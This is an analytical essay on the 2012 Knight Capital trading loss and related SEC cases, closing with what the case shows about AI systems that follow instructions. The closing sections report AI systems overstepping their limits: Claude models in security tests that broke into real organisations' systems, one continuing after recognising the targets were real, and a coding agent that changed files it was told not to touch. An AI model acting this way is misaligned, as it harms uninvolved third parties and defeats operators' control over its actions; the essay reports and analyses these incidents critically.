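Unlike SMARS, Goldman's system had circuit breakers that automatically blocked outgoing orders when the message rate became too high. Staff repeatedly lifted these blocks before the open and for two minutes after it. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that the employee who lifted them believed he had the authority, and that nobody objected. The bank's price checks were also much looser before the market opened than during regular hours. The SEC concluded that Goldman would have intercepted thousands of the orders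 if the regular limits had been in place.

Some of the errors at Merrill Lynch were mistakes by people giving orders. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* describes two examples. In September 2012 a trader sent a customer's order for 200,000 shares of Tyco to the market at once, although the customer had asked for it to be traded over the day. The price rose 4 percent in less than two seconds. In April 2013 Merrill used the wrong algorithm for an order to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, and the price fell by more than 99 percent in about the same time. The account mentions no software fault in either case, so both look like faithful execution of mistaken commands.

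Merrill had limits that should have caught such orders but had set them too high. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) cites a limit of 5 million shares per order in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. A single order could have equalled 63 days of normal trading without triggering the control. Merrill's reviews correctly found that its controls were functioning as expected, since the program would have blocked an order for more than 5 million shares, but they did not assess whether a limit that high was useful.

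| | Knight Capital | Goldman Sachs | Merrill Lynch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error** | Faulty old code on a server that missed an update | Wrong configuration of an options router | Mistaken commands, in the Tyco and Qualys cases |
| **Weakness in the controls** | No adequate check on the router's output and no automatic capital limit | Loose price checks, and circuit breakers that staff lifted | Limits too high to block harmful orders |
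| **Extent** | One morning | One morning | At least 15 disruptions, late 2012 to mid-2014 |
| **SEC penalty** | $12 million | $7 million | $12.5 million |

The kind of error made little difference to the main charge, since the SEC charged all three firms under the market access rule. NYU School of Law's *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated*, an entry in a database of enforcement cases, lists the provisions the SEC used against Merrill, which cover the general duty, capital limits, erroneous orders and reviews. The SEC had already used all of them against Knight. Knight's additional charges over short sales depended on the type of orders in the runaway trading, and would have applied whatever had caused those orders.

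The penalties are harder to interpret. They were not proportional to the firms' losses, since Goldman paid about 18 percent of what it had lost and Knight less than 3 percent. Merrill's penalty was the highest under the rule at that time, and the SEC stressed that the bank had failed to fix its controls quickly "despite multiple red flags". Markets Media's *Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* reports that exchanges fined Merrill another $3 million under the same rule. Repeated disruption and slow repairs seem to explain Merrill's large penalty better than the type of mistake does. But the three settlements differ in too many respects to show that the type had no influence.

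### Responsibility and prevention

Critics of this view can object that a duty to have controls establishes who must answer for a loss but doesn't settle what the system did. The dates in the SEC's order support this objection. The SEC found that Knight's breach had begun by 14 July 2011, more than a year before Power Peg sent its first runaway order, so it could have brought most of its case on 31 July 2012, before there was any malfunction to classify. Every finding about Knight's controls is consistent both with the view that Power Peg was defective and with the view that the server merely ran the program its operators had left on it.

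The objection is correct, but defenders of the SEC's approach can reply that their question is more useful, because a firm that wants to avoid its next loss does not know which kind of error will cause it.

Knight's history is the best evidence for this reply. After losing nearly $7.5 million to leftover test data in October 2011, Knight made three sensible changes. It restricted the quoting system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist. None of these affected SMARS. The SEC criticised Knight for trying only to prevent "the exact problem at hand from recurring", without asking whether it could stop erroneous orders from other systems or with other causes.

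One of the three changes, making a quoting system stop after a trade, was a good model for a broader control. It limits the damage even if the system's prices are wrong for an unforeseen reason. SMARS needed many trades to fill a large order, so it could not have stopped after each one, but it could have stopped once it had traded the full quantity. Knight would have needed to check where else it lacked such a limit.

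This view is weaker if it implies that a firm can ignore the kind of error altogether, because different controls catch different errors. Comparing the orders entering and leaving a router would have caught Power Peg, but not Merrill's Tyco order, because the quantity was what the customer had asked for and only the timing was wrong. A strict limit on the size of single orders might have caught the Tyco order, but would have let through all of Power Peg's small child orders. Whoever designs the controls therefore has to consider several kinds of error, even without knowing which will occur.

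Controls can also fail in the same ways as the systems they protect. Merrill's controls had the wrong settings, and Goldman's staff overrode theirs. In a separate case, the CFTC, the US futures regulator, found that Goldman's control for suspending disruptive trading in volatile markets malfunctioned on 29 December 2017 and let the trading continue. A firm has to know which kind of failure occurred before it can decide whether to correct code, change a setting or retrain staff.

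The kind of error matters least while the damage continues. Knight relied mainly on its technology team to find the fault while the router was still trading, and one of the team's attempted repairs spread the problem to seven more servers. The SEC concluded that the team had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. An instruction to disconnect SMARS if the 33 Account exceeded $2 million without explanation would have been enough, and staff could have followed it without knowing about Power Peg. Knight would have needed the correct diagnosis only before it switched the router back on.

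## Where the views part: whose specification, and which error

The four views differ on which specification defines what the router should do with a flagged order. They also differ on how much weight to give the broken count, the missed server and the missing controls in explaining what went wrong. Knight's engineers would have had to agree on both points before switching the router back on.

### Six specifications for one morning

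At least six things could serve as the specification for what Knight's systems did on 1 August.

| Specification | Who set it | What it applies to | Did the system meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quantities in the 212 orders | Customers | The router | No |
| Power Peg's original stopping rule | Knight's developers, by 2003 | The old function | No, and it had been unable to since 2005 |
| The plan that the flag would call the RLP code | Developers and operators, July 2012 | All eight servers | On seven servers until the rollback, and never on the eighth |
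| The program and flag actually present | Nobody chose the combination | The eighth server | Yes |
| The command to remove the new code | Operators, during the crisis | The other seven servers | Yes, but this defeated the purpose of the command |
| The $2 million limit on the 33 Account | Knight | The firm's positions | Knight exceeded it, but nobody had given it to the machine as an instruction |

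Whether the software failed depends on which specification is used to judge it. It failed by the standard of the customers' orders or the stopping rule, but it executed the program on the eighth server and the rollback command as given. Under the plan for the flag, the verdict differs between servers. The $2 million limit provides no basis for judging the software.

A student in *Miscomputation in software* says nobody can be sure a specification is complete, because new situations keep exposing gaps. Knight's loss exposed an obvious one, the missing requirement that a router running an old program refuse a flag whose meaning has changed. The table omits this requirement because no source shows that anyone at Knight had written or assumed it before the loss.

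Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the specifications apply to different things. A processor can run Power Peg's code correctly while the router buys too many shares. The views conflict when someone judges the whole event by one specification, so each side needs to argue for the specification it uses.

The customers' orders are the best standard for judging the router, because they were in force that morning and gave exact numbers. An order for 1,000 shares is therefore not open to an objection raised in the same dialogue, where one student suggests that the real specification of Google Translate was to produce a good and accurate translation, and another replies that this is closer to a marketing slogan.

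A defender of the router could still argue that it filled the customers' orders. Knight maintained that its clients came to no harm, so presumably they received their shares and the router did more than fill their orders. Floridi and colleagues make a similar distinction about a camera that overheats. Its function is to take pictures, and not burning anyone is a constraint on how it does so. On this model, the function of SMARS was to buy 1,000 shares, and buying no more was a constraint.

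The distinction is less convincing for a quantity than for heat, because an order for 1,000 shares already sets an upper limit. The SEC also describes child orders as "representative" of their parent, and after the thousandth share the parent had no unfilled shares for them to represent. Even if the limit was only a constraint, the router exceeded it. But the customers' orders cannot show why, because an outdated program, a broken count or a wrong setting could each produce the same surplus.

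**Power Peg's stopping rule** gives a more precise standard for locating the flaw, but Knight had retired the function it governed. Floridi and colleagues hold that an artefact can be dysfunctional only in its proper use. A telephone that makes a poor doorstop is not faulty, because nobody designed it to hold doors. In 2012 the flagged orders put Power Peg back to its old job of filling parent orders, so it was more like an old telephone that somebody plugs in by accident and that cannot end a call. This counts against saying that Power Peg was outside its proper use because Knight had retired it.

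It also matters whether Knight ever withdrew the rule that Power Peg had to stop. The SEC found that the firm disabled the count inadvertently, so Knight did not decide to drop the rule when it moved the count in 2005. If engineers had known what the move would do and accepted it because nobody used the function, the rule would arguably have lapsed. The mistake would then have been leaving the code where a flag could start it.

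The July plan is the natural standard for anyone who blames the deployment, because it records what Knight wanted that week. But part of the plan was an instruction to a technician to copy the new program to eight servers. The eighth server never received it, so the departure from the plan shows a failure in Knight's work, not in the code that server ran. The plan is also a poor guide to how serious the error was. If the old router had ignored the flag and filled the orders normally, Knight would have departed from the plan in the same way, but the only result would have been a few slightly worse prices.

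If the specification is whatever program and flag were on the eighth server, any server with sound hardware meets it, so meeting it proves little. A student called Alpha considers whether the specification for Google Translate could be to run a particular learning algorithm on text from the Ukrainian internet, but doubts that anyone specified that. Similarly, nobody at Knight specified that the eighth server should run Power Peg.

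This standard is still the right one for predicting what a machine will do next. Before removing the new code, Knight's staff needed to know how the old program would respond to the flag, and knowing what anyone intended the flag to mean would not have told them that.

The rollback command was a real instruction, and the servers carried it out. Whether that counts as success depends on whether a command's specification includes its purpose. People don't normally call a delete command defective because somebody deleted the wrong file, and the same reasoning favours judging the rollback by the literal command rather than its purpose. But this argument applies only to the trades that seven servers made after the rollback, and nobody has published how many there were.

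Knight set the $2 million limit itself, and a program could have enforced it. Nobody had connected the limit to the sending of orders, so SMARS did not violate it. The limit is better evidence about the firm than about the software, because Knight had decided how large the account should become but relied on people watching a screen to enforce that decision.

The customers' orders are therefore the best standard for judging whether the router worked, and by that standard it did not. This standard does not identify which of Knight's errors made it fail.

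### Taking away one error at a time

One way to find out what a loss depended on is to change one condition and ask what would have followed.

| Case | Likely result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All eight servers updated | No runaway orders that morning | The seven updated servers handled flagged orders correctly |
| One server missed, stopping rule intact | Orders go to the wrong function, which stops when they are full | Inference from the purpose of the count |
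| Stopping rule broken, nothing calls Power Peg | No harm | Knight's experience from 2005 to July 2012 |
| One server missed, stopping rule broken | Over four million trades and a loss of more than $460 million | The actual event |
| Both errors, with an automatic $2 million limit | Runaway orders for a second or two | Arithmetic from the average rate of trading |

The case with the stopping rule intact is the least certain, because the SEC describes what the count did but not the rest of Power Peg's logic, such as how it chose prices or whether it could trade on both sides of the market. It is therefore an inference that an intact rule would have limited the harm to misrouted orders.

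Power Peg might have lost money even with a working count, but the evidence for this is weak. A commentary written the day after the event, Martens (2012), quotes the reading of market data in which each paired purchase and sale of Exelon lost about 15 cents a share. Opposing orders from two customers could explain this. If the loss was instead part of Power Peg's design, and each of the 212 orders was for 1,000 shares, losing 15 cents on every share before the count stopped it would have produced a total loss of $31,800.

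The inference would fail if Power Peg could trade without adding to the count, for example if the count ignored sales, but no source suggests this.

On this evidence, the enormous loss required both the missed server and the broken count. That makes it hard to divide the loss between them. Let *e* be the small loss, in millions of dollars, from a missed server with a working count:

```
Neither error:           0
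Broken count only:       0
Missed server only:      e
Both errors:             460

Effect of adding the broken count to the missed server:   460 − e
Effect of adding the missed server to the broken count:   460
```

The two effects add up to almost twice the loss, so they cannot both be shares of it. Averaging over the order in which the errors are added gives each about $230 million. But the missing limit was also necessary for a loss of this size, and including it reduces each share to about $153 million. Adding the reused flag as a fourth condition reduces each share to $115 million. The 2005 change's share therefore falls from a half to a quarter without any new fact about that change, so the figures depend mainly on how many conditions one chooses to list.

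However, one of the two errors could have led to the failure without the other. Suppose the technician had updated all eight servers, and a week later Knight had uninstalled the RLP code because of an unrelated problem. If flagged orders had kept arriving, all eight servers would have run Power Peg, as the seven correctly updated servers did on 1 August after Knight uninstalled the code from them.

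A complete deployment would have prevented the loss that morning, but the danger would have remained for as long as Knight might go back to the old program. Restoring the count would have removed the danger of endless orders in both situations. This is the best counterfactual argument for the defect view, but the defect was not the only cause, because the reused flag was also necessary in both situations.

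### What started it and what made it large

If Knight had updated the eighth server or used a new flag for the RLP, Power Peg would not have started when the RLP opened that morning. With a working count or an automatic limit, Power Peg would still have started, but it would have done little damage. The rollback and the delay in disconnecting the router further increased the damage.

Part of the dispute disappears once two questions are separated. The deployment and the flag are relevant to why Power Peg ran on 1 August after years of doing nothing, and the count and the controls are relevant to why it cost $460 million.

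The SEC makes a similar distinction in its legal findings. It lists the unchecked deployment, the unread e-mails and the missing retest, and adds that the lack of controls in SMARS made these shortcomings "more consequential". It also concludes that a double-check of the deployment could have "averted the events of August 1", but only that a retest in 2005 could have identified the disabled count. Knight would still have had to repair or remove a function it had not used for two years, and it might reasonably have thought the work could wait.

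A fast automatic limit would have greatly reduced the loss. At the average rate of trading, a control that took one second to act after Knight's positions passed $2 million would have left it with about $4.5 million in positions. If Knight had lost the same proportion of these as it lost on the day, its loss would have been about $300,000.

That estimate assumes a better control than Knight could have made by connecting its existing tools. PMON fell behind in heavy trading, so a limit that relied on its figures would have acted late. According to the SEC, some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders still waiting to trade. The 33 Account also held positions from several sources, so a strict limit might sometimes have halted the router on an ordinary day.

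### Objections to reasoning from what did not happen

The Kitchen Soap post objects to this kind of counterfactual reasoning. It quotes Sidney Dekker's complaint that counterfactuals make people spend their time "talking about a reality that did not happen". They distract from the reasons people had for acting as they did, such as conflicting goals and too many things to watch at once.

This is a fair objection to using counterfactuals to explain why the technician missed a server. The claim that a second check would have caught the mistake contains no information about the technician's workload or instructions. But which conditions the loss depended on is a separate question, and nobody can answer it without asking what would have happened without one of them.

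The post's warning about outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result, does apply. Its example is whether Knight's precautions would seem more or less prudent if the firm had lost only $1,000. If the count had been intact, the technician would have made the same omission, and Knight might have lost about that much. The size of the loss is therefore a poor measure of how careless the omission was.

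Counterfactuals can also direct attention to the wrong remedy. In *Counterfactual Thinking About Accidents and the Human Error Fallacy*, Moore, Morris and Sim (1998) report three studies of how people imagine accidents turning out differently. They argue that such thoughts encourage people to blame human error and to change employees when they should change the technology or the organisation. At Knight, the missed copy is the easiest event to imagine differently, but a more careful technician would still have inherited a broken count and a flag with two meanings. Comparing several cases, as the table does, makes it harder to blame only the technician.

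### Three tests for telling the errors apart

Distinguishing between a defect, a deployment error and a faithfully executed instruction requires a test that people can also apply to other cases. The arguments about Knight suggest three such tests.

Asking what the operators knowingly chose gives a clear answer for the eighth server before the rollback, because nobody chose to run Power Peg there. It also gives a clear answer for the Merrill Lynch trader, who chose to send a large order to the market at once.

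The rollback is a less clear case, because staff chose the program version but not the function that would handle flagged orders. Requiring that staff knew about the function settles the matter, but that requirement is itself a decision about what counts as faithful execution.

The test is also hard to apply when several people each know only some of the relevant facts. One employee may have known what the flag used to start, while another decided to remove the new code. Combining their knowledge would suggest that Knight as a firm chose Power Peg, even though no individual did. And the test cannot distinguish a coding error from a deployment error, since nobody knowingly chose to break the count or to miss the server.

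Asking what had to change to fix the problem gives a clear answer when only one repair makes sense. If a clerk types an extra zero, somebody has to correct the order, and the program can stay as it is. The test gives no single answer for August 2012, because repairing any one of the count, the flag or the deployment would have prevented the runaway orders.

The changes a firm makes may not identify the error either, because engineers often remove whatever they suspect before they know what is wrong. If we treated the removal that Knight Capital Group announced on 2 August as a diagnosis, it would point to the new RLP code, which was sound.

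A stricter version of the test would be to find the smallest change that keeps the harm from returning. Copying the program to the eighth server protects Knight only until somebody restores the old version, whereas repairing the count still works after that. This favours the defect view. But if the criterion is protection against future harm, a limit on positions is better still, because it also covers errors unrelated to Power Peg, and the test would then favour the broadest safeguard, whatever the original error was.

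The test is whether a correct program would have behaved the same under the same settings. We keep the order, the flag and the installed version as they were, but suppose that the installed program meets its own specification.

| Case | With a correct version of the same program | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk types 10,000 instead of 1,000 | It still buys 10,000 | Mistaken command |
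| A program adds incorrectly and buys 1,100 | It buys 1,000 | Software defect |
| An old router reads 1,000 as 1,000 lots of 100 | It still buys 100,000 | Deployment error |
| Power Peg receives an order for 1,000 | It buys 1,000 and stops, but outside the RLP | Software defect for the surplus trades, deployment error for missing the RLP |

This is the most useful of the three tests because it lets different parts of the event fall into different classes. Restoring the count removes the surplus trades, but the customers' orders still go to the wrong function, and the same is true for the seven servers after the rollback. The comparison with the router that reads lots of 100 also shows why Knight's loss did not come purely from a deployment error. In that example both programs are correct and only their combination causes harm, while Power Peg would have traded without end even if Knight had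 used it on purpose.

The test depends on which program counts as correct. Substituting the new RLP program also removes the surplus trades, but only because it completes the deployment. The test therefore has to keep the installed version and judge it by its own specification. This brings back the question of whether Power Peg's stopping rule still applied in 2012, and anyone who thinks the rule had lapsed can reject the result.

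Floridi and colleagues face a related problem when they compare a misbehaving program with one that behaves well. They concede that comparing it with a faultless program that may not exist would explain nothing, so they turn to the requirements that both programs share. Knight's case is easier because the firm had a real program for comparison, a version of Power Peg from before 2005 with a working count.

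The test cannot establish whether a control was missing. For example, it cannot show whether Knight should have had a limit on its total positions, because a correct Power Peg would not have included one.

### The records that would settle more

Several of the remaining disagreements are factual, and Knight's internal records might settle them. The deployment logs should show how the technician installed the program, whether a script was involved and which servers received it. They might also resolve a conflict over dates. The August filing reproduced by Mondo Visione refers to "the installation that day of trading software", meaning 1 August, but the SEC found that the installation began on 27 July. Knight may have meant only that the software came into use on 1 August, or its staff may have installed something else that day.

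Using the time of the rollback from logs of the crisis and each server's order records, an investigator could count how many surplus trades came from the eighth server and how many from the seven that staff had returned to the old program. The investigator could then work out how much of the loss followed a command that Knight's operators deliberately gave.

The change records from 2005 and 2012 could show what the developers knew. If they include a note that moving the count would disable Power Peg and that this did not matter, the claim that the stopping rule remained in force would be weaker. A warning about the flag's old meaning would mean that somebody had accepted the risk of reusing it. The inference that an intact count would have kept the harm small could be tested against Power Peg's source code.

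The independent consultant's report is less certain to help. The settlement gave the consultant access to Knight's files and staff and required that the report go to the firm and the SEC's staff, but it did not require publication. The report was about whether Knight's processes and controls were adequate, so it did not have to reconstruct the events of 2012. McCrank reported that an earlier review by IBM was due in the autumn of 2012. That review may contain more about what happened because it began so soon after the loss, although it also concerned the firm's development processes.

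Kitchen Soap argues that the SEC's order cannot replace an engineering investigation, because the order's purpose was to compare Knight's conduct with the rules. The order leaves out the trade-offs that engineers considered and anything staff did well while diagnosing the problem. In US aviation, one agency regulates airlines and another, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. The post pointed out in 2013 that electronic trading had no equivalent of the Board, so no public body was responsible for finding out why the decisions at Knight had made sense to the people who made them.

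## What the case can show about AI systems that follow instructions

SMARS was not an artificial intelligence (AI) system, but several recent works on AI safety use Knight as an example because a machine seems to have done enormous harm simply by following its instructions. If so, a perfectly obedient AI might do the same whenever its operators made a mistake. Whether Knight is good evidence for that depends on what counts as obedience.

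### Literal instructions and intended results

A system can follow an instruction literally, or it can try to do what the person giving the instruction wants. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) used the second idea to define alignment, a central term in AI safety. He defined an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He later called this "intent alignment" on the podcast AXRP (2021).

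The definition covers motives but not knowledge or skill. Christiano gives the example of an assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because he is trying to do what that person wants, even though he is mistaken about what that is. Learning that the person prefers oranges would make him a better assistant without making him more aligned.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) set a different standard a few months later, asking how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". It was concerned with systems that use a loophole, such as a bug in a simulator, to get a high score without doing what the user had in mind. The assistant with the apples would fail this standard, because good motives are not enough to meet it.

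SMARS failed to do what Knight and its customers wanted, since neither intended the surplus trades. But Christiano defines alignment as trying to do what the operator wants, and that definition hardly applies to SMARS. The router stored the quantity each customer ordered, but it had no representation of the customer or of what the customer would think of an extra share. Christiano says that alignment becomes hard to discuss at very low levels of capability, for example if an assistant cannot recognise its operator. The Knight case can therefore illustrate literal execution, but it cannot show what happens when a system tries to do what its operators want.

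Suppose a clerk did the work of the eighth server, using an old manual that told her to use Power Peg for flagged orders. If she received a flagged order for 1,000 shares and followed the manual in good faith, she would handle the order the wrong way and the customer would miss the Retail Liquidity Program. But she would probably stop at 1,000 shares, whatever the manual said, because she would know that the customer did not want more.

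The clerk could do this only if she knew how many shares she had bought. If her only record was a total stuck at zero, she might keep buying for some time even though she meant well.

The case's evidence about good intentions comes from Knight's staff. The people behind the rollback were trying to do what the firm wanted, but they made the problem worse because they were wrong about what the flag would do. An AI with the same motives and false belief might well have done the same.

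### A failure probability from a single loss

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use Knight to illustrate how automation increases the harm from a failure. They attribute the loss to a "configuration error" that reactivated old code, and do not mention that the old code had lost its stopping rule. Their general formula is:

```
expected loss = P(failure)
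                × P(harm, given a failure and the level of automation)
                × average loss when harm occurs
```

Separating the first two factors is useful because a firm can make a failure less likely to cause harm, for instance with a faster way to halt the system, without knowing what the next failure will be.

To apply the formula to Knight, Srivastava and Sah rate the firm's automation at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, because its orders went out without human approval and with limited monitoring. They estimate its maximum exposure at $500 million and use the early figure of $440 million for the loss:

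```
$440 million = P(failure) × 0.9 × $500 million
P(failure)   = 440 ÷ 450 = about 0.98
```

Their conclusion that failure was nearly certain each time Knight deployed software rests on treating the $440 million it lost in one failed deployment as an expected loss. An expected loss is an average over many deployments, including all those in which nothing goes wrong. By the same method, a $300,000 house that burned down had a 100 percent chance of fire, and the identical house next door, which did not burn, had no chance of one.

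Estimating a failure rate requires counting deployments as well as failures. One disaster in 100 deployments would suggest a rate of about 1 percent, and one in 1,000 would suggest about 0.1 percent. Nobody has published how often Knight updated SMARS. Even with that number, the estimate would be rough and probably too high for brokers in general, since researchers study Knight because it had a disaster. If the figure of 0.98 were right, Knight would have lost an average of about $440 million on every deployment, more than all its cash.

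The other inputs are also doubtful. The 0.9 is a rating of how automated Knight was, but the calculation uses it as the probability that a failure causes harm, which Srivastava and Sah put near 1 in the same passage. The $500 million is a maximum, but the formula requires an average. Using the SEC's figure of $460 million for the loss gives 460 ÷ 450, or 1.02, which is too high to be a probability.

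Srivastava and Sah then use the 0.98 to estimate how much two kinds of precaution would have saved.

| Precaution | Calculation | Expected loss | Claimed reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger oversight | 0.98 × 0.15 × $500 million | $74 million | 83 percent |
| Better testing | 0.1 × 0.9 × $500 million | $45 million | 90 percent |

The 83 percent figure comes entirely from replacing 0.9 with 0.15, so it would be the same for any probability of failure, but 0.9 and 0.15 are both assumptions. The 90 percent figure depends on the faulty estimate. If the true probability of failure was one percent, a process that failed ten percent of the time would have been worse than the one Knight had.

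The oversight scenario includes a halt after five minutes, and estimating its benefit doesn't require a probability of failure. At a steady rate of trading, Knight would have built up a ninth of its positions by then, or about $740 million. A proportional loss would have been about $51 million.

### Checks on servers, alerts and orders

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) treat Knight as one of six failures with lessons for AI, alongside the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Equifax data breach. For Knight, they recommend checking a deployment on every server, removing dead code, handling alerts with more discipline and automating rollback.

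The first two would have kept Power Peg from running on 1 August. The advice on alerts is sound but incomplete. Knight had not designed the 97 warning e-mails as alerts, so somebody would first have had to decide that they mattered. Automated rollback could have made things worse by spreading the problem to the other seven servers sooner than Knight's staff did.

Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that none of their six systems inferred or generated anything, but they call the failures "identical in structure" to that of an AI agent, a program that chooses and takes actions, when it acts on a tampered document. They propose that no system should take a consequential action based on a single unverified input. That rule suits the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software relied on one sensor, better than it suits Knight. The 212 orders were genuine, and a second source would only have confirmed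 them. Knight needed to verify which program it was running and how many shares that program was buying.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) makes a more modest comparison, calling Knight "a robustness failure with no attacker". It examines academic designs for trading agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and reports that none describes a pre-trade limit or kill switch outside the model. A limit written into the model's instructions works only if the model follows it.

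Products that people can already use are somewhat better protected. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) surveyed 26 systems in which LLMs trade options and found that 17 can trade without a mandatory human step and 13 can incur a loss with no upper bound. Of the 22 that can place orders, only 10 have a full pre-trade limit, the safeguard that Knight lacked. Human approval does not remove the danger, since two brokers' products require the customer to approve every order and can still incur an unbounded loss. In another system the model can only veto trades, so it cannot cause a loss by itself. The survey describes what the systems permit and did not measure actual losses.

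### Wrong settings in Anthropic's security tests

A closer parallel involves AI systems that did have choices to make. On 30 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each model had to break into a fictional network and find secret information. The written instructions described the network as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran the test environment had left the internet available.

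| | What the operators set | What the system was told | What it chose for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knight's eighth server** | An old program with access to live markets | The quantity of each order, and a flag set to "yes" | |
| **Anthropic's models** | A test environment with an open path to the internet | To find the secret, in a simulation with no internet access | Which systems to attack, how, and whether to stop |

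In both cases the operators had set something without knowing it. Anthropic's models treated real systems as part of a test, which is the reverse of what led to Knight's earlier loss in October 2011, when its market-making desk used test data as if it were real.

The last column is empty for Knight because its server had no decision to make. Anthropic's three models had a choice, and they acted differently once there were signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised that it had reached real systems and continued. The second considered the possibility but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest concluded that its target was real and stopped. All three had received the same false information, so the operators' error cannot fully explain what each model did. At Knight, by contrast, staff returned seven servers to the old program, and all seven behaved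 just as the eighth had.

Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, the harness being the software and settings around a model. It found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. This assessment is convincing for the early part of each run, when the models had little reason to doubt what they had been told, but less so for the runs that continued after a model had recognised a real target. Anthropic says the model assumed the target was part of the exercise, but that does not fully remove the doubt. The assessment is also Anthropic's own, made while it was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

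Anthropic published the kind of count that is missing for Knight. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found six that led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. That rate applies only to this mixture of models and tests. It is not the chance that a model will attack a real system after its operators have told it that everything is simulated.

### A warning about obedience or a lesson about limits

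Those who read Knight as a warning about obedience can point out that SMARS had no mechanism for rejecting an absurd order. A human trader with an order for 1,000 shares would have stopped buying long before the millionth share. Darapaneni and colleagues argue similarly, tracing their six failures to systems that acted without an independent check. The blog Entropic Thoughts also supports this reading, concluding that everything at Knight worked as designed. As firms hand more work to machines, fewer people can notice an absurd command and refuse it.

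The loss is weak evidence about the dangers of perfect obedience, because SMARS, Knight's order router, followed only the program and flag on each server, as any computer with working hardware does. If obedience means following the customer's order, a perfectly obedient router would have bought 1,000 shares and stopped.

Other market events fit the warning better than Knight does. Merrill Lynch's systems sent the Tyco order just as the trader had entered it, and the price jumped. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) argues that automated systems can destabilise a market together even when each behaves exactly as designed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses the 2010 flash crash as a case study, with the caveat that it was the work of algorithms rather than AI agents, and any use of Knight needs the same caveat.

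The other reading of the Knight case is that firms should test the systems they run and limit what those systems can do. This reading doesn't depend on any account of how systems follow instructions, because such limits work whether a system follows its instructions, misinterprets them or is defective. The evidence from Knight supports it much more directly than the first reading.

*Software is infrastructure* recommends formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification. It counts configuration files as part of software but concentrates on programs, as most verification does. Even a correct proof that Knight's new code always stopped would not have applied to the eighth server, which was running different code.

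### What carries over to AI agents

The speed of Knight's trading is relevant to any AI agent that can trade without approval. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* cites Aldridge and Krawciw's 2017 argument that risk monitoring has to work on the same time scale as the trading it oversees. Knight's monitoring program fell behind when trading was heaviest. Speed mattered less in Anthropic's case, where the earliest incidents dated from April and the company found them in July.

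Stale components are a problem for AI systems too. The SEC found that Knight had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data, a weakness that the October 2011 loss had already exposed. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) cites Amazon's account of a March 2026 incident in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Like Power Peg, the wiki page was harmless until something used it, but the engineer at Amazon could have questioned the old information before it affected the live system.

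In both cases, people also missed warnings. Knight's staff did not act on the e-mails about Power Peg, and Anthropic's test records contained evidence of the breaches before anyone looked for it. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner could have reviewed those records more thoroughly. Neither of the two affected organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion.

The Knight case is a poor guide to AI systems that can depart from their instructions, because SMARS could run the wrong code but could not decide to ignore an instruction. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of AI agents that write software, describes one that was explicitly told not to modify any existing code. It changed core configuration files anyway, and the system failed to start.

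Each of Knight's orders also specified a number of shares, an exact measure of success that many tasks for AI agents lack. Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where the models could look for the secret, so there was no equivalent number to check. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of which systems were in and out of scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. Knight's customers supplied a limit with every order, but Anthropic's operators would have had to write this one themselves.
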